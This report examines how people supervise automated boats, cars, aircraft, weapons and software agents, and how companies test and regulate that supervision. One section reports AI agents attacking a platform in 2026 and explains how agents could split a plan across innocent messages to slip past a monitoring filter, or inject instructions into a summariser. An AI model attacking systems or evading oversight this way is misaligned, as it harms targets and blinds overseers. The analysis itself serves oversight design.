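With four boats, the operator has a fifth of the shift free, but boats still wait 42 seconds on average. In the sandbank example, the operator had only 35 seconds to spare, and in this model about four in ten requests wait longer than that. The company could therefore conclude from the operator's free time that four boats are manageable, even though a boat heading for the sandbank would often get help too late.

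The simple formula has proved too optimistic in tests. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell reported in 2008 that including waiting times reduced its predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent in a simulation of independent drones. The longest delays occurred when operators lost situation awareness and failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even for highly automated drones that needed attention only in exceptional cases, predicted capacity fell by 20 per cent.

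The formula can also be too pessimistic if the operator directs several machines at once. In trials for DARPA, one person commanded more than a hundred ground and air robots by assigning tasks to whole groups. This works if losing a few robots hardly matters. The survey company can't accept losing one boat in four, so it needs an estimate based on its worst hour, with a limit on how long any boat may wait.

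### Watching a machine that rarely needs help

The operator has to keep watching between requests. Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events, often declines within half an hour. Norman Mackworth showed this in experiments in the 1940s, in which participants watching a pointer move around a dial began to miss its occasional double jumps. Fatigue may not be the only reason, since Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) point out in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* that drivers also perform badly after just a few minutes of automated driving. They suspect underload, in which a task demands so little that people give it less attention.

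Cars provide the most evidence, because many people now supervise a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared such systems with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. The results below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

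| Outcome with partial automation | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower, not significant | 0.08 higher to 0.15 lower |
| Looking away from the driving task | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 |

Drivers who gave up the steering therefore had no less mental work on average, but they watched the road less. The confidence interval for workload is narrow enough to exclude even a small reduction. The workload result also agrees with *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road study of people new to partial automation. That study measured heart rate and reaction time in four cars and found strong statistical evidence that manual and partially automated driving were equally demanding.

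The finding about side tasks is weaker than the average suggests. It comes mainly from three simulator samples with a large effect (0.76), while the seven on-road samples showed no significant difference. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias for side tasks and workload, but not for where drivers looked. An experimenter sat in the car in nearly all the on-road studies, so drivers may well have behaved better than they would have alone.

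*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* suggests that when drivers look away from the road, their attention shifts to what they are looking at. Drivers later recognised an average of 6 roadside billboards when automation was on and 4.43 when they drove manually. They also remembered about 70 per cent of the billboards they had looked at with automation on, compared with 50 per cent in manual driving. In a survey, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79 per cent of respondents said they always monitored the road in manual driving, but only 62 per cent said so for partial automation. People tend to overstate their good habits, so the true figures are probably lower.

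A workload questionnaire is therefore a poor test of whether the operator is watching the boats. The company could instead record how long each boat goes without the operator looking at it. It could also give the operator work that requires looking at the boats, such as confirming the end of each survey line, but another boat may need help while the operator is doing this.

### Taking over

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) reviews research for the US Army on changes of control in the cockpit. It recommends clear signals of when and why control is being transferred, ample warning, and information about the system's status and performance. An operator who takes over boat 2 by remote control needs to know why the software is handing over control, what is nearby, how much time is left and how the controls are currently set. The last of these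 is easy to forget, but if the software is holding 28° of rudder against the rope on the propeller shaft and the remote control starts with the rudder centred, the boat will swing as soon as the operator takes over.

Drivers take over the controls in just under three seconds on average, according to a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues. Without an emergency, they can take longer, and times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds in a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton. But Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before they steered steadily again. A three-second handover therefore gives drivers time to grasp the wheel but not to find out what the other cars are doing.

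Pilots can also respond within seconds if they don't have to diagnose anything first. The designers of airliner collision avoidance systems assume that a pilot will begin climbing within five seconds of an instruction to climb. Unlike an autopilot disconnection, the instruction specifies what to do, so the pilot can follow it before understanding the traffic.

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. According to the French accident investigators, one pilot announced within about two seconds that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning made the diagnosis harder. It stopped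 when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the data, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall.

The survey company can calculate how much warning a takeover requires, again with invented numbers. The operator needs 20 seconds to notice the request, 10 to read it and 15 to check the pictures, and the radio link adds 5. The first useful command therefore arrives after 50 seconds, and a boat moving at two metres per second travels 100 metres in that time. If the operator first has to spend 40 seconds on another boat, the distance is 180 metres. The boat should therefore slow down or stop as soon as it requests a takeover, wherever stopping is safe, so that it isn't close to a collision when the operator takes control.

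### An experiment with 24 Army aviators

Designers must also decide whether the machine may transfer control by itself or must leave that choice to the operator. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a 2026 US Army report, with 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, the aviators simultaneously responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on target and balanced fuel tanks. When a computer model estimated that the workload was too high, the automation could take over one of these four jobs, which it did about as well as a novice. When the estimate fell too low, it could give the job back.

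Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions, which combined voluntary or forced handoff with a transparent or opaque display. "Handoff" meant turning help with one job on or off, so the experiment didn't test emergency takeovers. With voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the system made the change and the aviator couldn't prevent it. The transparent display had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, while the opaque display had only the switches.

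Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload, that voluntary handoff improved trust, and that opaque displays with voluntary handoff were best overall. They recommend this combination as the default for demanding flights. Their averages support only some of these conclusions. Higher scores are better for every measure in this table except rated workload.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
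|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated workload, 0 to 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

The case for voluntary handoff is fairly good. Aviators understood the situation better and did much better on the radio when they made the decision to hand off themselves. They also spent less time checking the fuel task while the automation was running it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as trust. However, one of the questions used to measure understanding was which tasks the system had automated, and people naturally remember switches they pressed themselves.

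The case against transparency is weak. The report says that transparent displays reduced multitasking efficiency, performance on the warning lights and the ability to predict what comes next, but its table shows that aviators did better on all three, on average, with the transparent display. Workload ratings hardly differed. Either the table or the interpretation must contain an error, and until the Army resolves this, the experiment is not a good reason to remove information from a cockpit. The extra panel also described the aviator's estimated workload, not anything outside the aircraft, so the result would be weak evidence about a message such as "yacht ahead".

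Whether a system should wait for approval before changing modes also depends on time. Approving each change adds to the operator's workload, and nobody can approve a change that has to happen within a second. An autonomous boat could reasonably stop without approval but wait for consent before it hands the steering to the operator.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles an hour, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation found that the employee had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

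The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

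A rough calculation shows how little warning the employee had. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres a second. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, then another 23 metres while braking hard. The employee therefore needed an alert about 3.8 seconds before the impact, but when the alert came the car was less than 4 metres away. An alert at first detection would have been early enough. But at that point the software had not yet predicted that Herzberg would cross the car's path, and operators soon ignore an alarm that sounds for every object in the next lane.

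The design therefore relied on an attentive operator, and Uber had done little to keep the operator attentive. It had earlier removed a second employee from its test cars. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

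The operator, who was watching a phone, clearly bears some of the blame, but the evidence on vigilance suggests that Uber should have expected some of its operators to stop watching the road. A camera that sounds an alert when the driver looks away, which some regulators now require in new cars, would have helped more than telling operators to pay attention.

### When agents write more than anyone can read

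Supervisors of software agents face the same limits on a larger scale. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all, but the attack lasted only a few days.

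A supervisor therefore needs software to select or condense the messages. The alarm formula applies to a filter that flags suspicious messages. Suppose that 70 of the 70,000 messages matter, and that the filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags about 766 messages, which take just over two hours to read, much less time than reading all 70,000. But only 9 per cent of the flagged messages matter, and a tired reader may begin to skip them. The filter also misses three or four that matter, and the supervisor cannot tell which ones.

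The calculation assumes that each message is either harmless or not. But agents can spread a plan over many messages that look innocent separately, such as separate requests for a file, a password and a time. Even a very accurate filter will miss the plan if it examines the messages one at a time.

A summary can bring such messages together, but it also leaves things out. "The agents tested the server and fixed two faults" may be true of 1,190 agents and omit the ten that were doing something else. Summaries usually describe what is typical, but a supervisor most needs to know about exceptions. If the summariser is a language model, it may miss the same things the agents miss. It may also treat text in an agent's message as an instruction, for example to leave a subject out. The designer can help by linking every statement in the summary to the original messages.

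Supervisors can check a filter by reading a random sample of the messages it didn't flag. Reading 300 messages takes fifty minutes. If none of them matters, the supervisor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the unflagged messages matter. But 1 per cent of 69,000 is nearly 700 messages, so supervisors can use a sample of this size to detect a filter that is failing badly, but not to establish that it missed nothing important.

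A company can also limit how much work the agents do before someone looks at it. For example, it could pause them whenever the flagged messages waiting for the supervisor would take more than thirty minutes to read. These pauses would make the agents finish later, and managers would probably want to raise the limit when a deadline approached.

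## Testing whether operators see and understand the system

A limit on boats per operator, or on unread messages, is useful only if the company knows what its operators notice and understand, and it has to watch them work to find out. The model requirement for the survey boats, that at least 90 per cent of trained operators can explain a turn within ten seconds, implies a test, but the company still has to decide which operators to test, how many, and under what conditions. The boats and their numbers are still invented.

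### A test from start to finish

The company first chooses operators who resemble the people who will do the job. This rules out the supplier's engineers. Keen volunteers are also a poor choice, because they would probably make the display look better than it is. If half of the future operators will be former launch crew and half new to boats, the test group should have the same mix.

The operators then take the company's normal training course. If it lasts two days, a third day of coaching just for the test would spoil the result.

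The next step is a scenario-based test, which the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (2022) recommends for technology that affects pilots' decisions and awareness. Each operator supervises four simulated boats through ordinary work, with ferries and radio calls, for long enough to settle into a routine. In the second hour, without warning, boat 3 misclassifies glare as a yacht and turns towards the sandbank. The simulator records every command and its time.

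The test team should ask most of its questions after this failure. If someone stops the simulation after ten minutes to ask which boats have left their lines, the operator will know to watch for that.

A company can test the supervisors of a software agent in the same way, and more cheaply, because it can copy the agent's workspace instead of building a simulator. The agent may act differently each time, so the company should record one run in which the agent deletes the wrong soundings, and replay that run to each supervisor until they step in.

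### A measure for each requirement

| Requirement | Measure | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Questions during the work about what the boats are doing | Operators' ratings of their own awareness |
| Understandable | Predicting a boat's next act, and naming what it can't do | Reciting the manual |
| Usable | Time and errors on each task, with ratings of workload and usability | The ratings |
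| Useful | Total hours, gaps and damage for a whole survey, compared with the old launch | The operator's hours |

To test predictions, the team can stop a recording just before a boat acts and ask operators what it will do in the next thirty seconds. The team has to choose the moments carefully, because "it will stay on its line" is the right answer most of the time.

The draft requirement for understanding, which asks for eighteen right answers about twenty situations, has a similar flaw. If eighteen of the situations are within the boats' abilities, someone who always answers "within" will pass without knowing about the nets. If only ten are within their abilities, that person will score ten and fail.

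The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success at the task. The System Usability Scale converts agreement with ten statements into a score from 0 to 100. These ratings are useful because two displays can produce the same times and errors while one exhausts the operator.

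To judge whether the boats are useful, the company needs to compare them with the launch under similar conditions. If it tests the boats in a calm month and the launch in a stormy one, the boats will look better than they are, so it should alternate the two. It must also count rare losses. If the company loses a boat once in fifty surveys and replacing it takes 500 person-hours, the average survey takes 10 more person-hours. This raises the total from 84 to 94, still under the limit of 100. A trial of ten surveys would probably include no such loss, so the company would have to add an estimate.

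### Asking operators what they know

The two best-known ways of measuring situation awareness use questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the team freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays, and asks the operator questions such as which boats are turning, why, and which will need help next. The team then compares the answers with those of experts who know the whole situation. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the work continues with the displays visible. The operator gets one question at a time and may put it off until a convenient moment, and the team records the answer and the time it took.

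*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines fourteen reviews that cover more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. In this table, "sensitivity" is the share of studies in which a tool detected a difference the researchers expected.

| Tool | What the review found |
|---|---|
| SAGAT | Sensitivity of 85.5% in 152 studies, and 94% in the 64 that used it as intended |
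| SPAM | Sensitivity of 64%. Scores also vary with workload |
| Self-ratings | Mostly unrelated to SAGAT and SPAM scores |
| Ratings by an observer | Often less reliable for awareness than for other skills |
| Eye tracking | Related to SAGAT scores in 4 of 10 studies |

SAGAT comes out best, but its figures call for some caution. The evidence comes from reviews by Mica Endsley, who invented the technique, though they cover more than 200 studies by many research groups. Critics have objected that filtering results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well the scores predict performance. The percentages also rest on the assumption that the researchers were right to expect a difference. If two displays were equally good and SAGAT correctly found no difference, the study would count against it. Part of the rise to 94 per cent may come from leaving out studies with too few participants.

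Moens and colleagues advise a demanding procedure, with at least two or three freezes per scenario, at random times three to six minutes apart, and none in the first three minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain ten to fifteen questions, which leaves eight to twelve seconds per question. Participants need three to five practice trials. The team also has to write its own questions, and if it leaves out nets, operators who never think of nets can get excellent scores.

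SAGAT hides the displays, so its results depend partly on what the operator remembers. An operator who can find the reason for boat 3's turn in two seconds has little need to memorise it. The ten-second requirement is therefore closer to SPAM. However, SPAM can disturb the work: it harmed performance or raised workload in six of fifteen studies, while none of eleven studies found such an effect for SAGAT. The company could use SAGAT to compare displays during development and a timed question for the contract. Operators shouldn't be able to postpone that question, because they could wait for a quiet moment, which would make the result too good.

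*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) urges military testers to agree now on a standard measure of individual operators' situation awareness, because awareness in teams of people and AI will be harder to measure. A standard measure would help buyers compare suppliers, but its questions would still have to fit each machine.

High awareness does not guarantee a good result either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. An operator may know where boat 3 is going and still press the wrong button, or miss its turn and succeed because the tide happens to help. The team therefore has to measure both what operators know and what they do.

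### Liking a display is not understanding it

Moens and colleagues report that operators' ratings of their own awareness mainly reflect confidence and workload, although these ratings are much easier to collect than test results. People who finish a task successfully may also rate their awareness highly even when it was poor. An operator who has had a quiet shift will probably report good awareness of boats that didn't need attention.

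Ratings of trust have the same weakness. In the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency raised the students' ratings of trust and usability but did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often. Similarly, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants trusted a more reliable aid more and rated it as more usable, but they were no better or worse at rejecting its mistakes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites earlier research in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively.

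The ratings are still useful because they measure satisfaction, which is part of ISO's definition of usability, and operators may avoid a display they dislike. But they don't measure whether operators understand the boats, so a supplier can't use them as proof of that.

### Measuring calibrated reliance

The team can measure reliance on the boats with the sensitivity *d*′ from the student experiments, which comes from signal detection theory. Suppose an operator accepts 90 per cent of correct turns and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The corresponding points on the bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations above the middle and 0.52 below it, and *d*′ is the distance between them:

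*d*′ = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.30) = 1.28 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.8.

An operator who accepted correct and wrong turns equally often would have a sensitivity of 0. But operators with the same sensitivity can behave very differently, as these three show. Each sees 90 correct turns and 10 wrong ones.

| | Correct turns accepted | Wrong turns accepted | *d*′ | Correct turns stopped | Wrong turns allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
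| Operator A | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | 9 | 3 |
| Operator B | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 27 | 1 |
| Operator C | 97% | 53% | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |

All three distinguish good turns from bad equally well, but they differ in bias, or how readily they accept the boat's turns. The company would prefer B if a wrong turn can sink a boat, and perhaps C if it can only scratch the paint. A test report that contains only *d*′ would not show this difference, so the company should ask for the acceptance rates for both good and bad turns.

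A test with few wrong turns also gives an unreliable *d*′. If an operator rejects every wrong turn, *d*′ cannot be calculated, because *z*(0) is negative infinity. Tatasciore and colleagues use a common correction that replaces 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of wrong recommendations. With this correction, an operator who accepts 90 per cent of correct turns and no wrong ones gets a *d*′ of 2.4 if the test has four wrong turns and 3.2 if it has twenty, despite being equally good in both cases.

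This is one reason the students' aid was wrong a quarter of the time. Nobody would buy a survey boat that failed that often, and operators who saw so many failures would become suspicious. The team can measure *d*′ afterwards with a set of recorded turns, but it needs a separate measure of how operators respond to a failure they don't expect.

### How many operators to test

If nine of ten operators pass the test, the observed pass rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate among all the company's future operators could easily be 70 per cent. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent would pass, the company needs a result that would rarely occur if the true rate were lower.

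Suppose the true share is exactly 90 per cent. The chance that 29 operators all pass is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

or just under 5 per cent, and it is smaller still if the true share is below 90. If all 29 pass, the company can therefore make the claim. With 28 operators, the chance is 5.2 per cent, which is slightly too high.

If the company wants to allow one failure, it must add the probability that exactly one operator fails. With 46 operators, this gives

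0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.008 + 0.040 = 0.048.

Engineers use the same arithmetic to test people who inspect metal parts. ASTM's *Data Points* explains that an aerospace inspector who finds 29 out of 29 flaws has demonstrated a detection rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

This protects the buyer from a bad display, but it is hard on the supplier of a good one.

| Failures allowed | Operators needed | Chance of passing if 95% of all operators understand the display | If 99% do |
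|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

A display that 95 per cent of operators understand meets the requirement but would fail the smallest test about three times in four, so a supplier with a good display may want to pay for the larger test.

Both sides have to agree on the number of people beforehand. If the supplier can respond to one failure among the first 29 people by testing 17 more, for a total of 46, a display at exactly 90 per cent has a 7 per cent chance of passing instead of 5. The calculation also requires 29 different people. Asking ten operators three questions each does not give thirty independent results, because someone who misreads the first message will probably misread the next.

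A company with ten operators can't run this test on its own staff. Inspection tests face the same problem, and NASA has published guidance for those with fewer than the usual 29 flawed specimens. If all ten operators pass, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 74 per cent of similar operators would. That falls short of the requirement but may be enough for the decision. If 74 per cent replaces 90 per cent in the earlier calculation, operators would catch 47 per cent of the failures (0.74 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is still above the 40 per cent at which the boats start to reduce errors.

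### The first surprise

Testers learn the most from a failure the first time an operator encounters it. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes a study in which Casner and colleagues tested eighteen pilots on a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and followed the procedures less well when the event surprised them.

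A failure is less surprising when an operator has seen it before. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, an experiment on failures without any alert, notes that participants who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become practised at handling them. An operator who has just saved boat 3 from the sandbank will watch every later turn closely, whatever the display is like.

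Each operator therefore provides only one first response, so a company that wants 29 first responses to glare and 29 to a rope on the propeller shaft needs 58 people. Most companies will have to choose between failures. They could use the most dangerous one as the surprise and treat responses to later ones as supporting evidence. The operators should know that unusual events may occur, but not which or when, and the team should ask them not to discuss the test with colleagues who have yet to take it.

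The later responses can also be useful. If 60 per cent of operators catch the first failure and 95 per cent catch the third, practice evidently helps, and the company could add surprise failures to its training. It would then need to test the training on new people.

Even the first response in a test is probably better than it would be on the job, because people in a two-hour test expect something to happen, while an operator in the fourth month of quiet shifts may not. Including a long stretch of ordinary work before the failure makes the test more realistic but doesn't remove this difference.

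### Cheaper checks first

It makes little sense to use up 29 operators' first reactions to a surprise on a display with obvious faults. Testing the display with five people and a few recordings will reveal many of these faults. A message that confuses one operator in three has an 87 per cent chance of confusing at least one of the five. For a message that confuses one in ten, the chance is only 41 per cent, so a good result from five people is weak evidence that a message is clear.

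McDermott and colleagues at MITRE offer another early check, called a heuristic evaluation. An interviewer goes through the themes of their guide, such as observability and directability, and asks users what the system does well and where it falls short. They tried it in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype control station whose operators direct several uncrewed vehicles by calling ready-made plans, or "plays".

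| Theme | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A progress bar with a description of the current step, such as "retrieving routes" | The reason for plays that the system started by itself, and why it couldn't meet some of the user's preferences |
| Directability | Quick controls to pause, cancel or start a play | An easier way to move vehicles from one play to another |
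| Adaptability | New routes around closed airspace | A response to failed sensors. Vehicles carried on until the operator noticed |

The gaps are specific enough for a designer to act on. Plays that "just appear" are a serious fault because the operator has to investigate each one while the vehicles are already moving. Vehicles that keep operating with a failed sensor present a problem similar to the one with boat 2 and its rope.

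McDermott and colleagues first used a written questionnaire, but people's answers got shorter and worse as they worked through it. They now recommend interviews, in which the interviewer can follow up on interesting remarks. Members of the project team also answered successfully, based on what they had seen users do. This is convenient, but developers may judge their own design too favorably. The evaluation produces no error rates, and users can't report problems they never noticed. A company can use it to decide what to fix before the test, but not to predict whether the boats would pass.

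### Building the safety argument

A company that wants to operate the boats may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on the operator, it needs evidence for each step of the operator's task. The last column lists what the company can record while the boats are in service to check whether the operator still performs each step as the argument assumes.

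| Claim | Evidence before launch | Record in service |
|---|---|---|
| Operators understand why a boat turns | First responses of 29 operators | Reports of "what is it doing?" |
| They recognise wrong turns | Acceptance rates on recorded turns | Overrides, and wrong turns that nobody stopped |
| They stop the boat in time | Timed stops in the simulator and on the water | Late interventions |
| They have only four boats and the normal training | Staffing plan | Shifts with more boats or untrained relief staff |
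| The boats behave as they did in the test | Version number of the tested software | Changes after each update |

Companies can easily overlook the fourth claim. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects from a research programme on assuring autonomous systems. Only one, on AI for ambulance calls, applied a method for understanding the wider work around the technology. Its team used observations and interviews to study the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings together. Even projects specifically about safety mostly omitted this step, though one programme can't show how common the omission is elsewhere. For the boats, a day in the shore station might reveal that the operator also answers the company's telephone, in which case the test should include calls.

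Simulators also leave out other things, most importantly the failures that nobody thought of. The operator knows that no boat can sink, and the simulated glare may look unlike real glare. Preston and colleagues cite a study in which an AI tool classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians did, but became much less accurate on images unlike those in its training data. Moens and colleagues cite driving research in which people reacted faster on real roads than in simulators, so a simulator may also make operators look worse than they are.

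### What to record in service

Overrides are easy to count, but if operators override fewer turns each month, the boats may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking. The log contains only the mistakes that operators noticed, so the company also has to review some turns that nobody overrode.

Suppose operators rightly stop 6 of 1,000 turns. The company replays 250 of the other 994 and finds one that was wrong, which suggests about four in all. The operators would then be catching 6 of 10 failures, or 60 per cent, which is above the 40 per cent threshold. But because the sample contains only one wrong turn, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 per cent to nearly 100. The company would need to review several thousand turns before it could rely on the estimate.

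A late intervention is a stop or change of course that comes after the last safe moment, even if luck prevents any damage. Even a few deserve close study, because each one shows how an operator handled a real surprise for the first time, and the outcome is known. "What is it doing?" reports are even easier to collect. A button that lets the operator mark a puzzling moment with one touch will collect more of them than a form at the end of the shift, and the company can replay the moment to see what the display showed.

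A software update can invalidate a test result as soon as it is installed. Suppose operators intervened late three times in the 1,000 turns before an update and six times in the 1,000 after it. If nothing had changed, at least six of the nine late interventions would still fall after the update by chance about one time in four. If the same rates continued for 4,000 turns on each side, there would be 12 late interventions before and 24 after, and chance would put at least 24 of the 36 after the update only about 3 per cent of the time. At the boats' usual rate of one turn every ten minutes, 4,000 turns take 28 shifts.

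That is a long time to run four boats with a possible fault. The company could install the update on one boat first and, before that boat goes to sea, ask a few operators to predict the new version's behaviour from recordings. This group should include the most experienced operators, who know the old version so well that they may no longer read the labels.

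## How laws, standards and contracts enforce the requirements

A supplier might not retest its display after a software update unless someone can insist on it, such as a regulator who can keep the product off the market or a buyer with a well-written contract. Laws, standards and contracts differ in what triggers the duty, what the operator must be able to see or understand, who checks, and what happens if the product fails.

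### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators" and provides "transparent feedback on system status". Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while semi-autonomous ones engage only targets that an operator has selected.

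| Quality | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | How long this may take, and how many weapons one person may supervise |
| Useful | Tests of effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions | Whether the whole crew does better with the weapon than without it |
| Understandable | A readily understandable interface, and training in the weapon's capabilities and limitations | How many operators must understand it, and how well |
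| Observable | Transparent feedback on status | Whether the display must show progress or reasons |
| Directable | A weapon that ends an engagement or asks for input if it can't finish within the intended time and area | How quickly an operator must be able to stop it |

The 2023 directive is worded better than the version it replaced, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which called for "traceable" feedback. That could mean a record that someone studies afterwards. The 2023 text also gives an example of an understandable interface, one that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

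Another 2023 addition requires technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), who annotated the new text for the think tank CNAS, connects this to deep neural networks, which are often hard to explain. Because the wording is "by" rather than "to" relevant personnel, an engineer at a depot who can explain the software might satisfy the clause even if the operator gets no explanation.

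A poor display could still comply with the directive, since even boat 3's AUTO label arguably gives transparent feedback on status. The directive leaves the detail to other documents and makes senior officials responsible for "concrete, testable requirements", so an operator's protection depends on how well each programme writes those requirements.

The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles. If the US Navy bought the four survey boats, their operator would have no rights under it, even though the boats would be just as close to the ferries.

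### Who checks a weapon before it enters service

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, reviewers check that the interface is understandable and has been shown to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". For the first, they check whether the design allows such judgment, but their list doesn't include an understandable interface. Reviewers may therefore examine the interface closely only once it exists and is expensive to change.

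Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles would probably qualify. The interface and training requirements would still apply, but the armed service that owns the weapon would do more of the checking itself.

The directive's main sanction is to stop a weapon that fails the review from going ahead. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver doesn't lift the interface requirements, so the weapon must still be understandable, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it is.

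The directive also covers changes made after a weapon is fielded. The department's testing director can require additional tests of each new operating state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a test of the whole system. This rule makes sense for software with modes, because an update that adds a mode can change what an existing command does.

These requirements allow a weapon to fire without a person approving every shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Once someone has assessed the surroundings and deployed it, it may operate by itself. A weapon's category affects who reviews it, but the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must meet the same basic requirements. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t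 Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, which would make a rule that required understandable displays for only one category easy to evade.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

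These principles come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are also too few to estimate a rate for all 300. But uncertainty about monitoring is a bad sign, because operators' trouble with a system often appears only once it is in use. The office that promotes the principles is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

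### Rules that officials can change or waive

The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. News coverage through late October did not report a new version, so the 2023 text may still be in force in December. But the department doesn't always announce such changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the department approved new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it.

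The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. This definition combines observability with directability. The memorandum doesn't define or require understandability, so a new directive could follow it closely and still omit the clause on understandable interfaces. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment.

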